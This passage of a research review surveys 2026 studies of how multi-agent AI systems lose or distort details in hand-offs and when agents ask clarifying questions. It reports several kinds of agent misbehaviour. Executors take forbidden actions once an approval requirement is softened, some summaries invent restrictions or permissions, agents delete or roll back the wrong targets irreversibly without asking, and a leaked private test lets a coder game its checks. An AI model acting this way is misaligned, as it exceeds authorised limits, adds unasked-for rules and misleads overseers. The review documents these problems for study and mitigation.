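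Delegating agents also delegated the same task again after receiving a correct answer, in 6.4 per cent of cases for old facts and 8.8 per cent for new ones. This wastes calls but doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. In rare cases, they introduced an error by rejecting a correct answer. One GPT-OSS subagent correctly dated *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the delegating agent overruled it in favour of 2022, from its own memory. When delegation was optional, delegating agents answered 21 per cent of items from memory, sometimes wrongly.

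Stojanovska and colleagues don't divide the lost accuracy among these causes, so the 9-point gap on new facts doesn't measure how often delegating agents misread a request.

### Where delegation helped

Forced delegation beat the single agent in 10 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, lost in 21 and tied in one. Qwen had six of the 10 wins, including a gain of 25 points on new products. Claude improved from 0.73 to 0.89 on older products.

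Qwen was the weakest single agent overall and made the fewest tool calls. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that work with data. Delegation raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark where a single agent scored 45 per cent or less, by 14 points on average. It lowered accuracy in 13 of the 17 where a single agent scored higher than that. The gains were larger for models that often answered without using any tool, so delegation may help partly by making a model investigate. It must also help in other ways, because forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the delegated version, closed only 7 to 37 per cent of the gap.

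The four models in *Lost in Delegation* date from 2025. Newer ones may delegate better, but models still fill gaps from memory. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents, one of them running on the newer GPT-5.4. The agents' searches then drew less on the user's words and more on the models' stored knowledge, and their answers met the user's needs less well. The cited sources still supported the answers about as well as before. These agents worked alone, so the study doesn't show whether a newer delegating agent would pass its guesses on as facts. A newer model's training data may include Jimenez's novel, but the same problem will arise with books published after its cutoff.

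### The attempted fixes

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two changes to the agents' standing instructions. Telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches made almost no difference. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4 to 17.7 per cent for Qwen and rose from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent for GPT-5. They also told subagents to report pages they could not open. On the 2025 growth rates, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89, and lowered GPT-OSS's from 0.73 to 0.64.

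Neither change targeted wrongly added details. The researchers considered forbidding all assumptions but pointed out that some are useful. For example, one delegating agent added that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book.

A delegating agent could keep such knowledge and mark it as a guess:

> The user wants the release year of "The Night We Met" and doesn't say what kind of work it is. I know a song of that name by Lord Huron, but I may be wrong. List any other works with this title, including recent ones, with their years.

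The subagent could then distinguish the user's words from those it should doubt, and the delegating agent could compare the results with the rest of the list. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test an instruction of this kind. It would probably have alerted GPT-5 to the novel, but GPT-5 would still have had to choose between it and the song.

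## Needed details that never reach the subagent

GPT-5 could not have told its subagent that *The Night We Met* was a novel, because it didn't have that information. In other hand-offs, the delegating agent has a detail the subagent needs but omits it or passes it on in a weaker form. Several research groups measured such losses in 2026 by controlling or recording what information the sender had, then checking which details appeared in its message.

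### Sorting information by role

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out what each subagent needs to know. The model receives a project description, a list of two to six roles, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. In the assignment format, it lists the pieces that each role needs. In the writing format, it writes each role's instructions. In both formats, the model is told that an agent should get only the information it needs for its job. Every scenario also contains a distractor, such as advice on laying out a prompt, which may help the model with its own writing but is useless to any subagent.

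In one scenario, five agents solve optimisation problems. A theorist writes an analysis in one file, a coder writes a program in another, each of them has a reviewer, and a dispatcher decides whose turn it is. This is the correct distribution of the 12 useful pieces:

| Role | Pieces the role needs |
|---|---|
| Dispatcher | How to alternate between theory and code |
| Theorist | Problem context, what to deliver, theory toolbox, theorist's workflow, how to report back |
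| Theory reviewer | Problem context, theory toolbox, how to review theory, how to score, how to report back |
| Coder | Problem context, what to deliver, how to write the solution file, coder's workflow, how to report back |
| Code reviewer | Problem context, how to review code, how to score, how to report back |

Some pieces are easy to misplace. The other four agents need the piece on reporting back because it covers what to put in their reports, though it might seem to belong to the dispatcher, which receives them. Both reviewers need the rule for scoring work from 1 to 10. Without it, the instruction to review the code is underspecified, and a code reviewer might mark out of 100 or omit the mark, which the dispatcher relies on to run the project.

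The opposite mistake is a leak, in which a role gets a piece meant for another, such as the theorist receiving the theory reviewer's instructions. Leaks can do harm, since a coder that receives the private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. But an agent with an extra piece still has everything it needs, so it doesn't have to guess as it would after an omission.

A model passes a scenario only if every role gets all its pieces and nothing else. With 12 pieces and five roles, that takes 60 correct decisions. A model that made each one correctly with a probability of 0.97, independently of the others, would pass with a probability of only

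0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16.

The actual pass rates were about that low, averaging 17.2 per cent for the 33 models over 110 scenarios and both formats. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate at 62.0 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6-Terra at 42.7 per cent.

The assignment format tests whether a model can identify who needs which information, and the writing format tests whether it applies this when it writes. The average pass rates were close, at 18.6 per cent for assignment and 15.8 per cent for writing, but some models had a large gap between the two. GPT-5.5 was one of 14 models that did better at writing, passing 68.6 per cent against 55.5 per cent for assignment. GPT-5.4 did much worse at writing, with 2.3 per cent against 25.5 per cent.

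### Separating omissions from leaks

In the writing format, GPT-5.4 left out fewer of the pieces its subagents needed than any of the other 32 models, but its pass rate was 2.3 per cent. It failed because it copied in so much else, including the distractor, which went to an average of 1.7 roles per scenario. The table shows the writing results for six models.

| Model | Scenarios passed (%) | Needed pieces left out (%) | Surplus among the pieces included (%) |
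|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6 | 36.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.4 | 42.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 16.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 passed more often than GPT-5.4, but they left out over a third of what their subagents needed, which makes their results more worrying for anyone concerned about misreadings. Sonnet 5 had left out only 5.6 per cent in the assignment format, so it could mostly identify which role needed which piece.

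Some of the pieces counted as missing from Sonnet 5's prompts may have been there in different wording. The scoring program searches for each piece's distinctive words and phrases, and Sun, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it can count a good paraphrase as an omission. This was rare in the sample they checked by hand, where the program agreed with human labels on 99.4 per cent of 716 items.

In the assignment format, the model only lists numbers, so paraphrase cannot explain omissions. An analysis of 27 models found that in this format they often left out the general background to the project, which colleagues would already share. Depending on how the scenario arranged its roles, models failed to give this background to 12 to 39 per cent of the agents that needed it to produce work, and to 17 to 45 per cent of the reviewers that needed it.

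Some models put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the subagent would find the instruction only after opening the file.

Three small models passed no more often when told to plan first by listing what each role needed and why. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort had mixed results. On a subset of 30 scenarios, it passed 53.3 per cent at low effort, 63.3 per cent at medium and 53.3 per cent at high.

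PerspectiveGap scores only the instructions, and no subagent acts on them. A coder that isn't given the problem context might find it in the project's files, so an omission doesn't necessarily lead to a misreading. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and did not measure whether outsiders would agree. They also did not ask the models to rate their own performance, so the results can't show whether models are overconfident in the way human senders are.

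### The missing field name

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) could trace one kind of omission through to the finished product in *AppSci-Bench*. In this benchmark, a model has to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks commercial contracts against company policy. In the researchers' own set-up, a delegating agent interviews a simulated customer and passes the programming to a subagent. The subagent sees the project's files and whatever the delegating agent writes in two text fields, "task" and "context".

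The finished product has to accept documents in a fixed format. Each attachment has three named parts, and the document itself is in the part named `file_data`. The delegating agent's standing instructions include this format, but a subagent that isn't given the name has to guess it from many plausible ones. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished product never read the contracts it had to check.

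A product can lack the right name for three reasons, which need different remedies. In a *hand-off loss*, the delegating agent had the name but didn't pass it on. In an *elicitation gap*, the delegating agent never obtained the name. In an *implementation error*, the subagent received the name but still got the code wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues searched 292 builds by seven models and found hand-off losses in 29, or 9.9 per cent. All 29 involved attachments, and 24 occurred in the contract-checking task, whose description had no section on the input format. The description of a similar task, on customer calls, mentioned `file_data`, and only one build for that task lost the name. The delegating agents seem to have passed on details more reliably when the details were in the task description than when they were only in the standing instructions.

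Another 25 failures involved the format of the product's answers, which the delegating agent had to learn from the customer. In 19 of them, the agent never obtained this information, so a more careful hand-off would not have helped. The other six were implementation errors. Delegating agents also missed other requirements. The best model, Claude Opus 5, obtained 65 per cent of what the customer knew, compared with 83 per cent for human developers. When two Claude models received all the requirements in writing, their scores rose by 7 to 20 points, though the researchers did not test whether the increase exceeded the normal variation between builds.

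The 9.9 per cent is a lower bound on how often needed details went missing. The search could find only exact field names, but a delegating agent can also leave out a business rule, an answer from the customer or the conditions of a test. If the delegating agent supplied the field name only after the subagent had written the code, the case counted as an implementation error. Four of the seven tasks also had no attachments, so this omission could not occur in them. Among the 126 builds with attachments, the rate was 23 per cent.

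Contract-checking builds that lost the name in the hand-off scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. The missing name must account for some of this gap, since a product that can't read a contract can't check it properly. But the weaker models lost the name more often. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of its 18 builds with attachments and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Those two models therefore produced 12 of the 18 contract-checking builds that kept the name, and they would probably have scored higher anyway because they are stronger. Isolating the effect would require running the same model with and without the name in its hand-off. The closest comparison is between two builds by Opus 4.8. The one that lost the name scored 0.37, and the one that told the subagent to decode the file data scored 0.50, but one pair of builds is weak evidence.

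### When a requirement becomes a remark

A detail can reach the subagent in wording that makes a condition for acting look like a comment. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send out a summary before a deadline. The summary contains non-public information, so the security team has to approve it first, and it hasn't yet done so. A reviewing agent notices this, but the hand-off describes the approval as a formality that someone can complete afterwards and that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent reads the hand-off correctly, but since the hand-off misrepresents the rule, the agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

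The experiment had the same three stages: a reviewer with access to the policy identified the obstacle, a model wrote a hand-off, and an executor chose an action without seeing the policy. The researchers ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the obstacle correctly in every trial and nobody granted the missing approval, so any change in the requirement came from the hand-off.

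In the control trials, the hand-off stated that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. In the other trials, the model wrote the hand-off under conditions that might weaken the requirement, such as pressure to fit in with an existing plan. The table shows the results for the controls and five of these conditions.

| Type of hand-off | Requirement weakened or lost (%) | Executor chose the forbidden action (%) |
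|---|---|---|
| Full statement (control) | 0 | 0 |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Repeated descriptions of the matter as low-risk | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Requirement absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Summary with its fixed fields preserved | 27.8 | 0 |

The middle column counts cases in which a needed detail disappeared as well as those in which "must" became "maybe". A separate test shows more clearly that force matters. With unrepaired hand-offs, executors chose the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of trials. Adding only the fact that an approval was missing reduced this to 73.4 per cent, whereas adding only the statement that the action must stop reduced it to zero.

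The researchers also gave 64 damaged hand-offs to executors again. Restoring the full statement cut forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6 per cent, but left the faulty text in place for other agents that might read it later.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary hand-offs go wrong. The tasks were artificial, and several conditions deliberately put pressure on the requirement. The executors also had standing instructions to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to let caveats stop them, so once a requirement had become a caveat, taking the forbidden action came close to following their instructions. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini never chose the forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking mode on chose it in 58.3 per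 cent of trials.

Hand-offs can also introduce restrictions that nobody set. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines the summaries that agents write when they run out of space and a new instance takes over. Two models added an unsupported restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of summaries, and an unsupported permission in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. One cause was a vague line in the standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence that explained where requirements come from cut the rate of invented restrictions from 5.0 to 1.8 per cent in one set of summaries and from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent in another.

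Losses can build up when each summary is written from the previous one. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), this caused most of the loss in chains of hand-offs, and writing each summary from the original record removed that loss.

The model's ability also matters. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents simulated checks on bank customers. A fact that one agent discovered could have to pass through two hand-offs. With a delegating agent and subagents, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost the fact in 22 of 26 cases, and GPT-4.1 mini lost it in 1 of 18. With a single agent, neither model lost any, because there was no hand-off. When a warning sign was lost, nobody screened a risky owner, and when an innocent explanation was lost, the case was escalated needlessly. The samples are small, and both models are well behind the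 best of 2026.

### Shared files

A delegating agent that restates a specification from memory can omit or alter a field name. If the subagent can read the original specification, the delegating agent only has to point to the file. Pointing to the file also uses much less of the subagent's context window than passing along a full trace.

Srivastava and colleagues have indirect evidence that this would work. They gave the same tasks to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, where one agent reads the specification in a file and writes the code itself. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had each lost the field name in 4 of 18 builds when the work was delegated, but in the coding agents neither failed to read an attachment in 18 builds.

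But the coding agents both had the file and worked without a hand-off, so this comparison can't show how a subagent with the file would do. The researchers plan to give their subagents the file but have not yet reported results. The overall scores are an even poorer guide, because Claude Code used about 1.5 times as many tokens with Opus 5 and three times as many with Opus 4.8.

A shared file also can't contain information that nobody has found out. Two builds by the coding agents failed because the agent had never asked the customer which fields the answers should contain. And the instruction to read the file has to appear outside it, or the subagent won't know the file exists.

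### Fixed fields and ordinary language

Some researchers think the underlying problem is ordinary language. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2025) describes a message as *l* = *f*(*h*), where *h* is the sender's internal state and *f* turns it into words. Different states can produce the same words. A delegating agent might write "research the semiconductor shortage" whether it wants research on the chip shortage of 2021 (state *h*₁) or 2025 (state *h*₂). Then *f*(*h*₁) = *f*(*h*₂), and a subagent that has only the words can't tell which shortage the agent meant.

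Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier agent systems used formal languages, such as KQML, that gave each type of message a precise meaning. Newer protocols such as A2A standardise how agents exchange messages, but the content of those messages is still ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues would prefer models to exchange their internal states more directly, in numerical form.

Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment in which such messages work better. It is also weaker than it seems, because losing a difference between two internal states does no harm if the difference doesn't affect the task or if the receiver's context restores it. An exact copy of the sender's state would also reproduce the sender's mistakes, such as GPT-5's misreading of *The Night We Met* as a song. People could no longer read the messages to find out what had gone wrong, and Zhou and colleagues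 themselves call this readability an irreplaceable advantage of ordinary language.

Fixed fields are less drastic. The message stays readable, but the sender has to fill in certain details separately, and some fields accept only values from a list. The next table shows how this could clarify several ambiguous or underspecified instructions.

| Instruction | Fixed field and value | What the field leaves open |
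|---|---|---|
| "Clear the notifications" | Action: delete | Which notifications |
| "Email the suppliers with the overdue invoices" | Attachments: none | What the email should ask for |
| "Copy the folder to the archive and then delete it" | Delete: the original folder's path | Whether to keep a backup |
| "You could add a cache" | Status: optional | How large the cache should be |
| "Research the semiconductor shortage" | Year: 2025 | How thorough to be |

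Each field works because its designer foresaw the choice between readings. A list of actions removes the double meaning of "clear", and a file path shows what "it" refers to. With separate fields for recipients and attachments, the grouping of the words no longer matters, and a status field makes the force explicit. Before any subagent starts work, software can also check that the sender has filled in the year, but not that 2025 is the year the user meant.

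The experiment with missing approvals provides some support. Summaries that preserved their fixed fields weakened the requirement in 27.8 per cent of trials, compared with 97.2 per cent for repeated summarising. The detail that summaries with fixed fields lost most often was who could give the approval. The comparison may not isolate the effect of the fields, because in a related set of tests the researchers varied the fields, the number of summaries and the framing together.

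A field that accepts free text can contain every ambiguity that an ordinary message can. The subagents in AppSci-Bench received their instructions in two fixed fields, but the sender could write anything in either and did not have to include the name `file_data`. *MarkovSim* (2026) sets stricter rules for computer simulations. Its agents hand over work only in files with a predefined layout, and an engineer approves the plan before an agent carries it out. But the task description is still ordinary text, and the executing agent sees only the plan. A step that said "refine the grid near the wall" could fit the layout and still not specify which wall or how fine a grid.

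Even a field that accepts only a number can have an ambiguous label, as "release year" would be for the Lord Huron song.

A required field can also make a sender guess. If GPT-5 had been required to choose between "book", "film" and "song" for *The Night We Met*, it would probably have chosen "song". The list should include "not stated", so the subagent knows it still has to find out which it is.

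## Asking before acting: software tasks with details removed

A subagent told to "update the tests" could ask which reading the sender meant. To measure how much asking helps, researchers have taken software tasks that agents can do, removed details from them, and let the agents question a simulated user who still has those details. Agents that ask solve many more tasks than agents that have to guess, but most models rarely ask unless told to.

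### How Ambig-SWE removes the details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 problem reports, or *issues*, from real Python projects. Human annotators had already checked that each issue gives a programmer enough information to fix the problem, and the project's own tests show whether a fix works. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that kept the technical terms but was too abstract for someone to solve the problem. For example, one summary describes "a method" failing on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method. Most of these summaries are underspecified rather than ambiguous, despite the benchmark's name.

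Each model worked under three conditions. In Full, it had the complete issue and the developers' discussion of it. In Hidden, it had only the summary and could not ask questions. In Interaction, it had the summary and could question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o. This user had the complete issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change. It answered only from this material, and if the answer wasn't there, it said it didn't have the information.

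In the Interaction setting, the agent was told that the user was holding back details and that it had to ask for them in no more than three messages. The comparison therefore shows how well agents use the answers, but not whether they would have asked without being told to.

### What the answers were worth

Every model solved significantly more tasks in Interaction than in Hidden, and significantly fewer than in Full.

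| Model | Tasks solved in Interaction (%) | As a share of its result in Full (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 89 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55 | – | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40 | up to 80 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28 | up to 80 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 | 59 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 54 | 2.6 |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report separate results for tasks where the agent learned which files to change and tasks where it did not, and the first column combines them. Elsewhere they give different figures for the top two models, 46 and 41.8 per cent, so those two rows are less certain than the rest.

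The paper's best-known figure is an improvement of "up to 74%" over working without interaction. This must be a comparison with Hidden, since no model did better in Interaction than in Full. It must also be a relative gain rather than one of 74 percentage points, because even the best model solved only about 62 per cent of the tasks in Interaction. A model that went from 20 to 34.8 per cent would have improved by 74 per cent and would still fail about two tasks in three.

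The agents sometimes asked for information they could have found in the code. DeepSeek-V2 asked which files to change in 31 per cent of tasks and solved 13 per cent of those, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 asked in only 12 per cent of tasks, and the answer made less difference. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the file locations, apparently because it searched the project for them anyway.

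### Noticing that something is missing

In a second experiment, the agents received either a complete issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. An agent decided correctly if it asked about a summary or went ahead with a complete issue, so an agent that always or never asked would be right half the time. The researchers tried three wordings, ranging from a neutral invitation to ask to a warning that success depended on having every detail.

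| Model | Correct, neutral wording (%) | Correct, strongest wording (%) | Asked needlessly, strongest wording (%) | Failed to ask, strongest wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 89 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 76 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 | 63 | 6 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 52 | 93 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 51 | 4 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

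Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the middle wording, at 84 per cent. Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything and had the opposite effect on DeepSeek. Qwen never asked under any wording, although it had asked more questions than any other model when required to. It could ask for the details, but either didn't recognise that it needed them or recognised this and still didn't ask.

The test was easy in one way, because the summaries look very different from complete issues. Real incomplete issues often contain code and error messages that make them look more complete than they are. But the researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked after the third turn would be counted as not asking.

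Newer systems do better but still miss gaps. *Ask or Assume* (2026) uses one agent to spot missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 per cent of a similar set of tasks, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that the method still often misses necessary questions. It proposes searching widely for possible questions, then keeping only the ones that matter. In its own comparison, this worked better for all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

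Gaps that appear only during the work are harder still. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races but is given no time limit, and it may discover only after examining the database that nothing there defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the missing details, but 39 per cent when it had to decide for itself what to ask. On the programming tasks, its rate fell from 69 to 9 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 67 to 1 per cent. The drops are this large partly because an agent has to fill every gap in a task to pass.

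### What makes a question useful

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) compared three kinds of defect in 750 short programming problems. They removed the goal, removed technical conditions, or replaced a precise term with a loose one such as "organize", which could mean sorting a list, grouping its items or removing duplicates. GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of the clear problems but only 9 per cent of the defective versions when it could not ask questions.

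GPT-4o had its lowest success rate with loose terms, at 6.7 per cent, compared with 9.8 for missing goals and 10.4 for missing conditions. These percentages fit a set of 164 problems, of which it would have solved 11, 16 and 17 respectively, so the ranking depends on very few problems. A loose word may still be harder to notice than a gap, because the instruction looks complete.

Eleven coding agents, all encouraged to ask questions, then questioned a scripted user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95 per cent of the missing conditions, averaging 1.5 turns per recovered condition, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 per cent and averaged 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to ask about several things at once, such as the sort order and the type of data. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one and waited for the reply before asking about the other. Needing few turns did not guarantee a high recovery rate, as CodeLlama-70B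 averaged only 1.6 but recovered just 39 per cent of the conditions.

A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared questions that the full issue answered with questions it didn't. The answerable ones tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. The unanswerable ones were often about the program's inner workings, which the person reporting a fault is unlikely to know.

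They also sorted missing information into six kinds: the error itself, the expected behaviour, how to implement the fix, outside references, the steps that reproduce the fault, and the software version or environment. In 700 tasks with various kinds removed, information about the error was most strongly associated with success, but the statistical uncertainty was large enough that the order of the six could change. The paper is inconsistent about how often each kind is missing from real issues. Its table gives 65 per cent for the error and 33 per cent for the expected behaviour, but its text has them the other way round. Its claim that the most commonly missing kind is not the most valuable holds only if the figures in the text are correct.

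The researchers used these findings to train a small model, Clariti, to write questions for a separate coding agent. Training rewarded questions that were specific to the issue, not already answered in it, answerable by the user, and about the more valuable kinds of information. The table shows the results on 250 incomplete issues.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Questions per task |
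|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| None needed (complete issue) | 41.6 | 0 |

Clariti and GPT-5 differ by only three tasks solved, so Clariti's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Each question from Clariti added 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. About 26 per cent of Clariti's questions were about the error, compared with only 10 per cent of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, Clariti asked none.

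The researchers' conclusion that unanswerable questions do active harm is less well supported. When they trained without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 per cent. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 per cent, and GPT-5 nano, also at 34 per cent, solved more tasks, so something else about the questions must have changed too.

### When an answer comes too late

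Suppose an agent spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. It now has to rebuild the report, which the same answer at step two would have prevented. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly answers lose their value. Without waiting for the agent to ask, they inserted the missing detail as a message from the user after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps the agent normally needed. The table gives the share of tasks in one benchmark that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

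| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Nearly every step depends on the goal, so an answer about the goal loses most of its value by 30 per cent of the way through the task. The samples are small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of detail. In a set of code repairs with a missing rule or limit, agents that got the answer after 90 per cent of the steps succeeded at a rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never got it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none.

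When models could choose whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of 100 sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These times are far too late for questions about the goal.

An agent should ask about the goal at once but explore before asking about anything else. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11 per cent when it had only the task description. Claude's Sonnet models took a similar approach in Ambig-SWE, exploring the code first and then asking only about what they could not find there.

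### Going ahead on a stated assumption

An agent can also choose the most likely reading, do the work and tell the sender what it assumed. This doesn't interrupt the sender, and a user who has gone home for the night will find a result in the morning instead of a question. Undoing a code change under version control takes a minute.

Agents can also find many missing details themselves. In Ambig-SWE's Hidden condition, Qwen 3 Coder had to fix how a program interpreted two-digit years. It worked out the correct rule from its knowledge of internet standards, without help from the user, though it may have seen the solution in training because the projects are public. Looking for details also costs money, and Claude Sonnet 4 explored so much in the same condition that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 tasks.

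None of these benchmarks directly tests stated assumptions. Trinh and colleagues excluded gaps that an agent could fill by guessing or searching, so asking is less necessary in ordinary work than their results suggest.

A third option is to show the sender a draft. This is how the three might look for the subagent that has to "update the tests":

| Option | What the subagent sends | Main weakness |
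|---|---|---|
| Question | "Should I correct the three failing tests, add new ones or finish the framework move?" | Work stops until the sender replies |
| Stated assumption | "I took this to mean the three failing tests, and left the framework alone." | The sender may not read it, or may read it after building on the result |
| Draft | The three changed lines, for approval before they go into the project | The work is wasted if the reading was wrong |

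Stating an assumption prevents a silent misreading only if the statement covers the choice that mattered. For example, "I assumed you wanted the tests to pass" would be true under all three readings, so it wouldn't show which one the agent had chosen.

A draft can reveal a difference neither side had thought of. A user who never considered which kind of quarter the report should use will notice the mistake when the first column says "January to March". The draft should therefore be short and early, perhaps just one column of the report. Approval can also become automatic. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" is likely to miss one that should be refused.

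### Actions that nobody can undo

The argument for going ahead depends on mistakes being easy to correct. If an agent told to "clear the notifications" sends them to every customer, a note explaining its assumption comes too late. Under the worked example's rule for when to ask, the agent should therefore ask even when it is fairly sure if a mistake would be more serious.

Agents don't seem to follow this rule. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly the instruction described the action and its target, and whether a mistake would be contained or cause widespread, permanent damage. The agents didn't have to ask permission for each command.

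Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0 per cent when it was not. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered far more. With an exact target, agents did what the user wanted and nothing else in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. With the least specific targets, this fell to 8.6 per cent, because agents picked a plausible object and acted on it.

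Agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but not as the danger increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is unclear, such as which of three branches to delete, but nothing specific to ask when the danger is high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a related problem by having agents rate their confidence in the action separately from their uncertainty about the request, so an agent can report that it is certain how to delete a branch but does not know which one the user meant.

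How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program and 10.5 per cent of runs in another program, OpenCode, possibly because Codex offers a more obvious way to ask. Two of the three models in the study, Codex-5.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small versions, and larger models may be more careful.

Before doing anything irreversible, the agent should state its assumption and wait for a reply. For example, it could list the branches it is about to delete. Because the agent may not recognise the danger, Ji and colleagues also recommend that the system itself block destructive commands until someone outside it confirms them.

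### When the sender is another agent

A subagent's question goes to the delegating agent, which may be unable to reply. In 2025, Anthropic's lead agent waited for all its subagents to finish, so it could not have answered a question from one of them in time to help.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a shared standard for communication between agents, lets an agent ask for details missing from a request. It treats each piece of delegated work as a task with a state, such as "working" or "completed". The receiving agent can change the state to "input-required" and attach a message explaining what it needs. The sender replies with a message that carries the same task identifier, and the receiver continues.

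The protocol standardises the exchange, but the receiving agent still has to notice the missing detail, decide whether it is worth asking about and word the question well. The sending agent has to be running, watch for the change of state and find the answer. The protocol does not check that the answer matches what the user wanted.

The delegating agent may not know the answer to a subagent's question. If a subagent had asked GPT-5 whether *The Night We Met* was a song or a book, GPT-5 could have answered correctly only by passing the question on to the user. GPT-5 already believed it was a song, so it would more likely have said so, leaving the subagent more confident in the wrong reading. Some of the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied answered one another from assumptions in this way.

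According to *UA-ChatDev* (2026), existing teams of programming agents treat every reply as equally reliable. UA-ChatDev's agents estimate each reply's reliability from the probabilities the model gave to its words, and look for outside information when the estimate is too low. This could catch a low-probability guess, but probably not a mistake the model gave high probability, like GPT-5's. It would be safer for the delegating agent to quote the user's words when it answers, or to say that it has no answer and forward the question.

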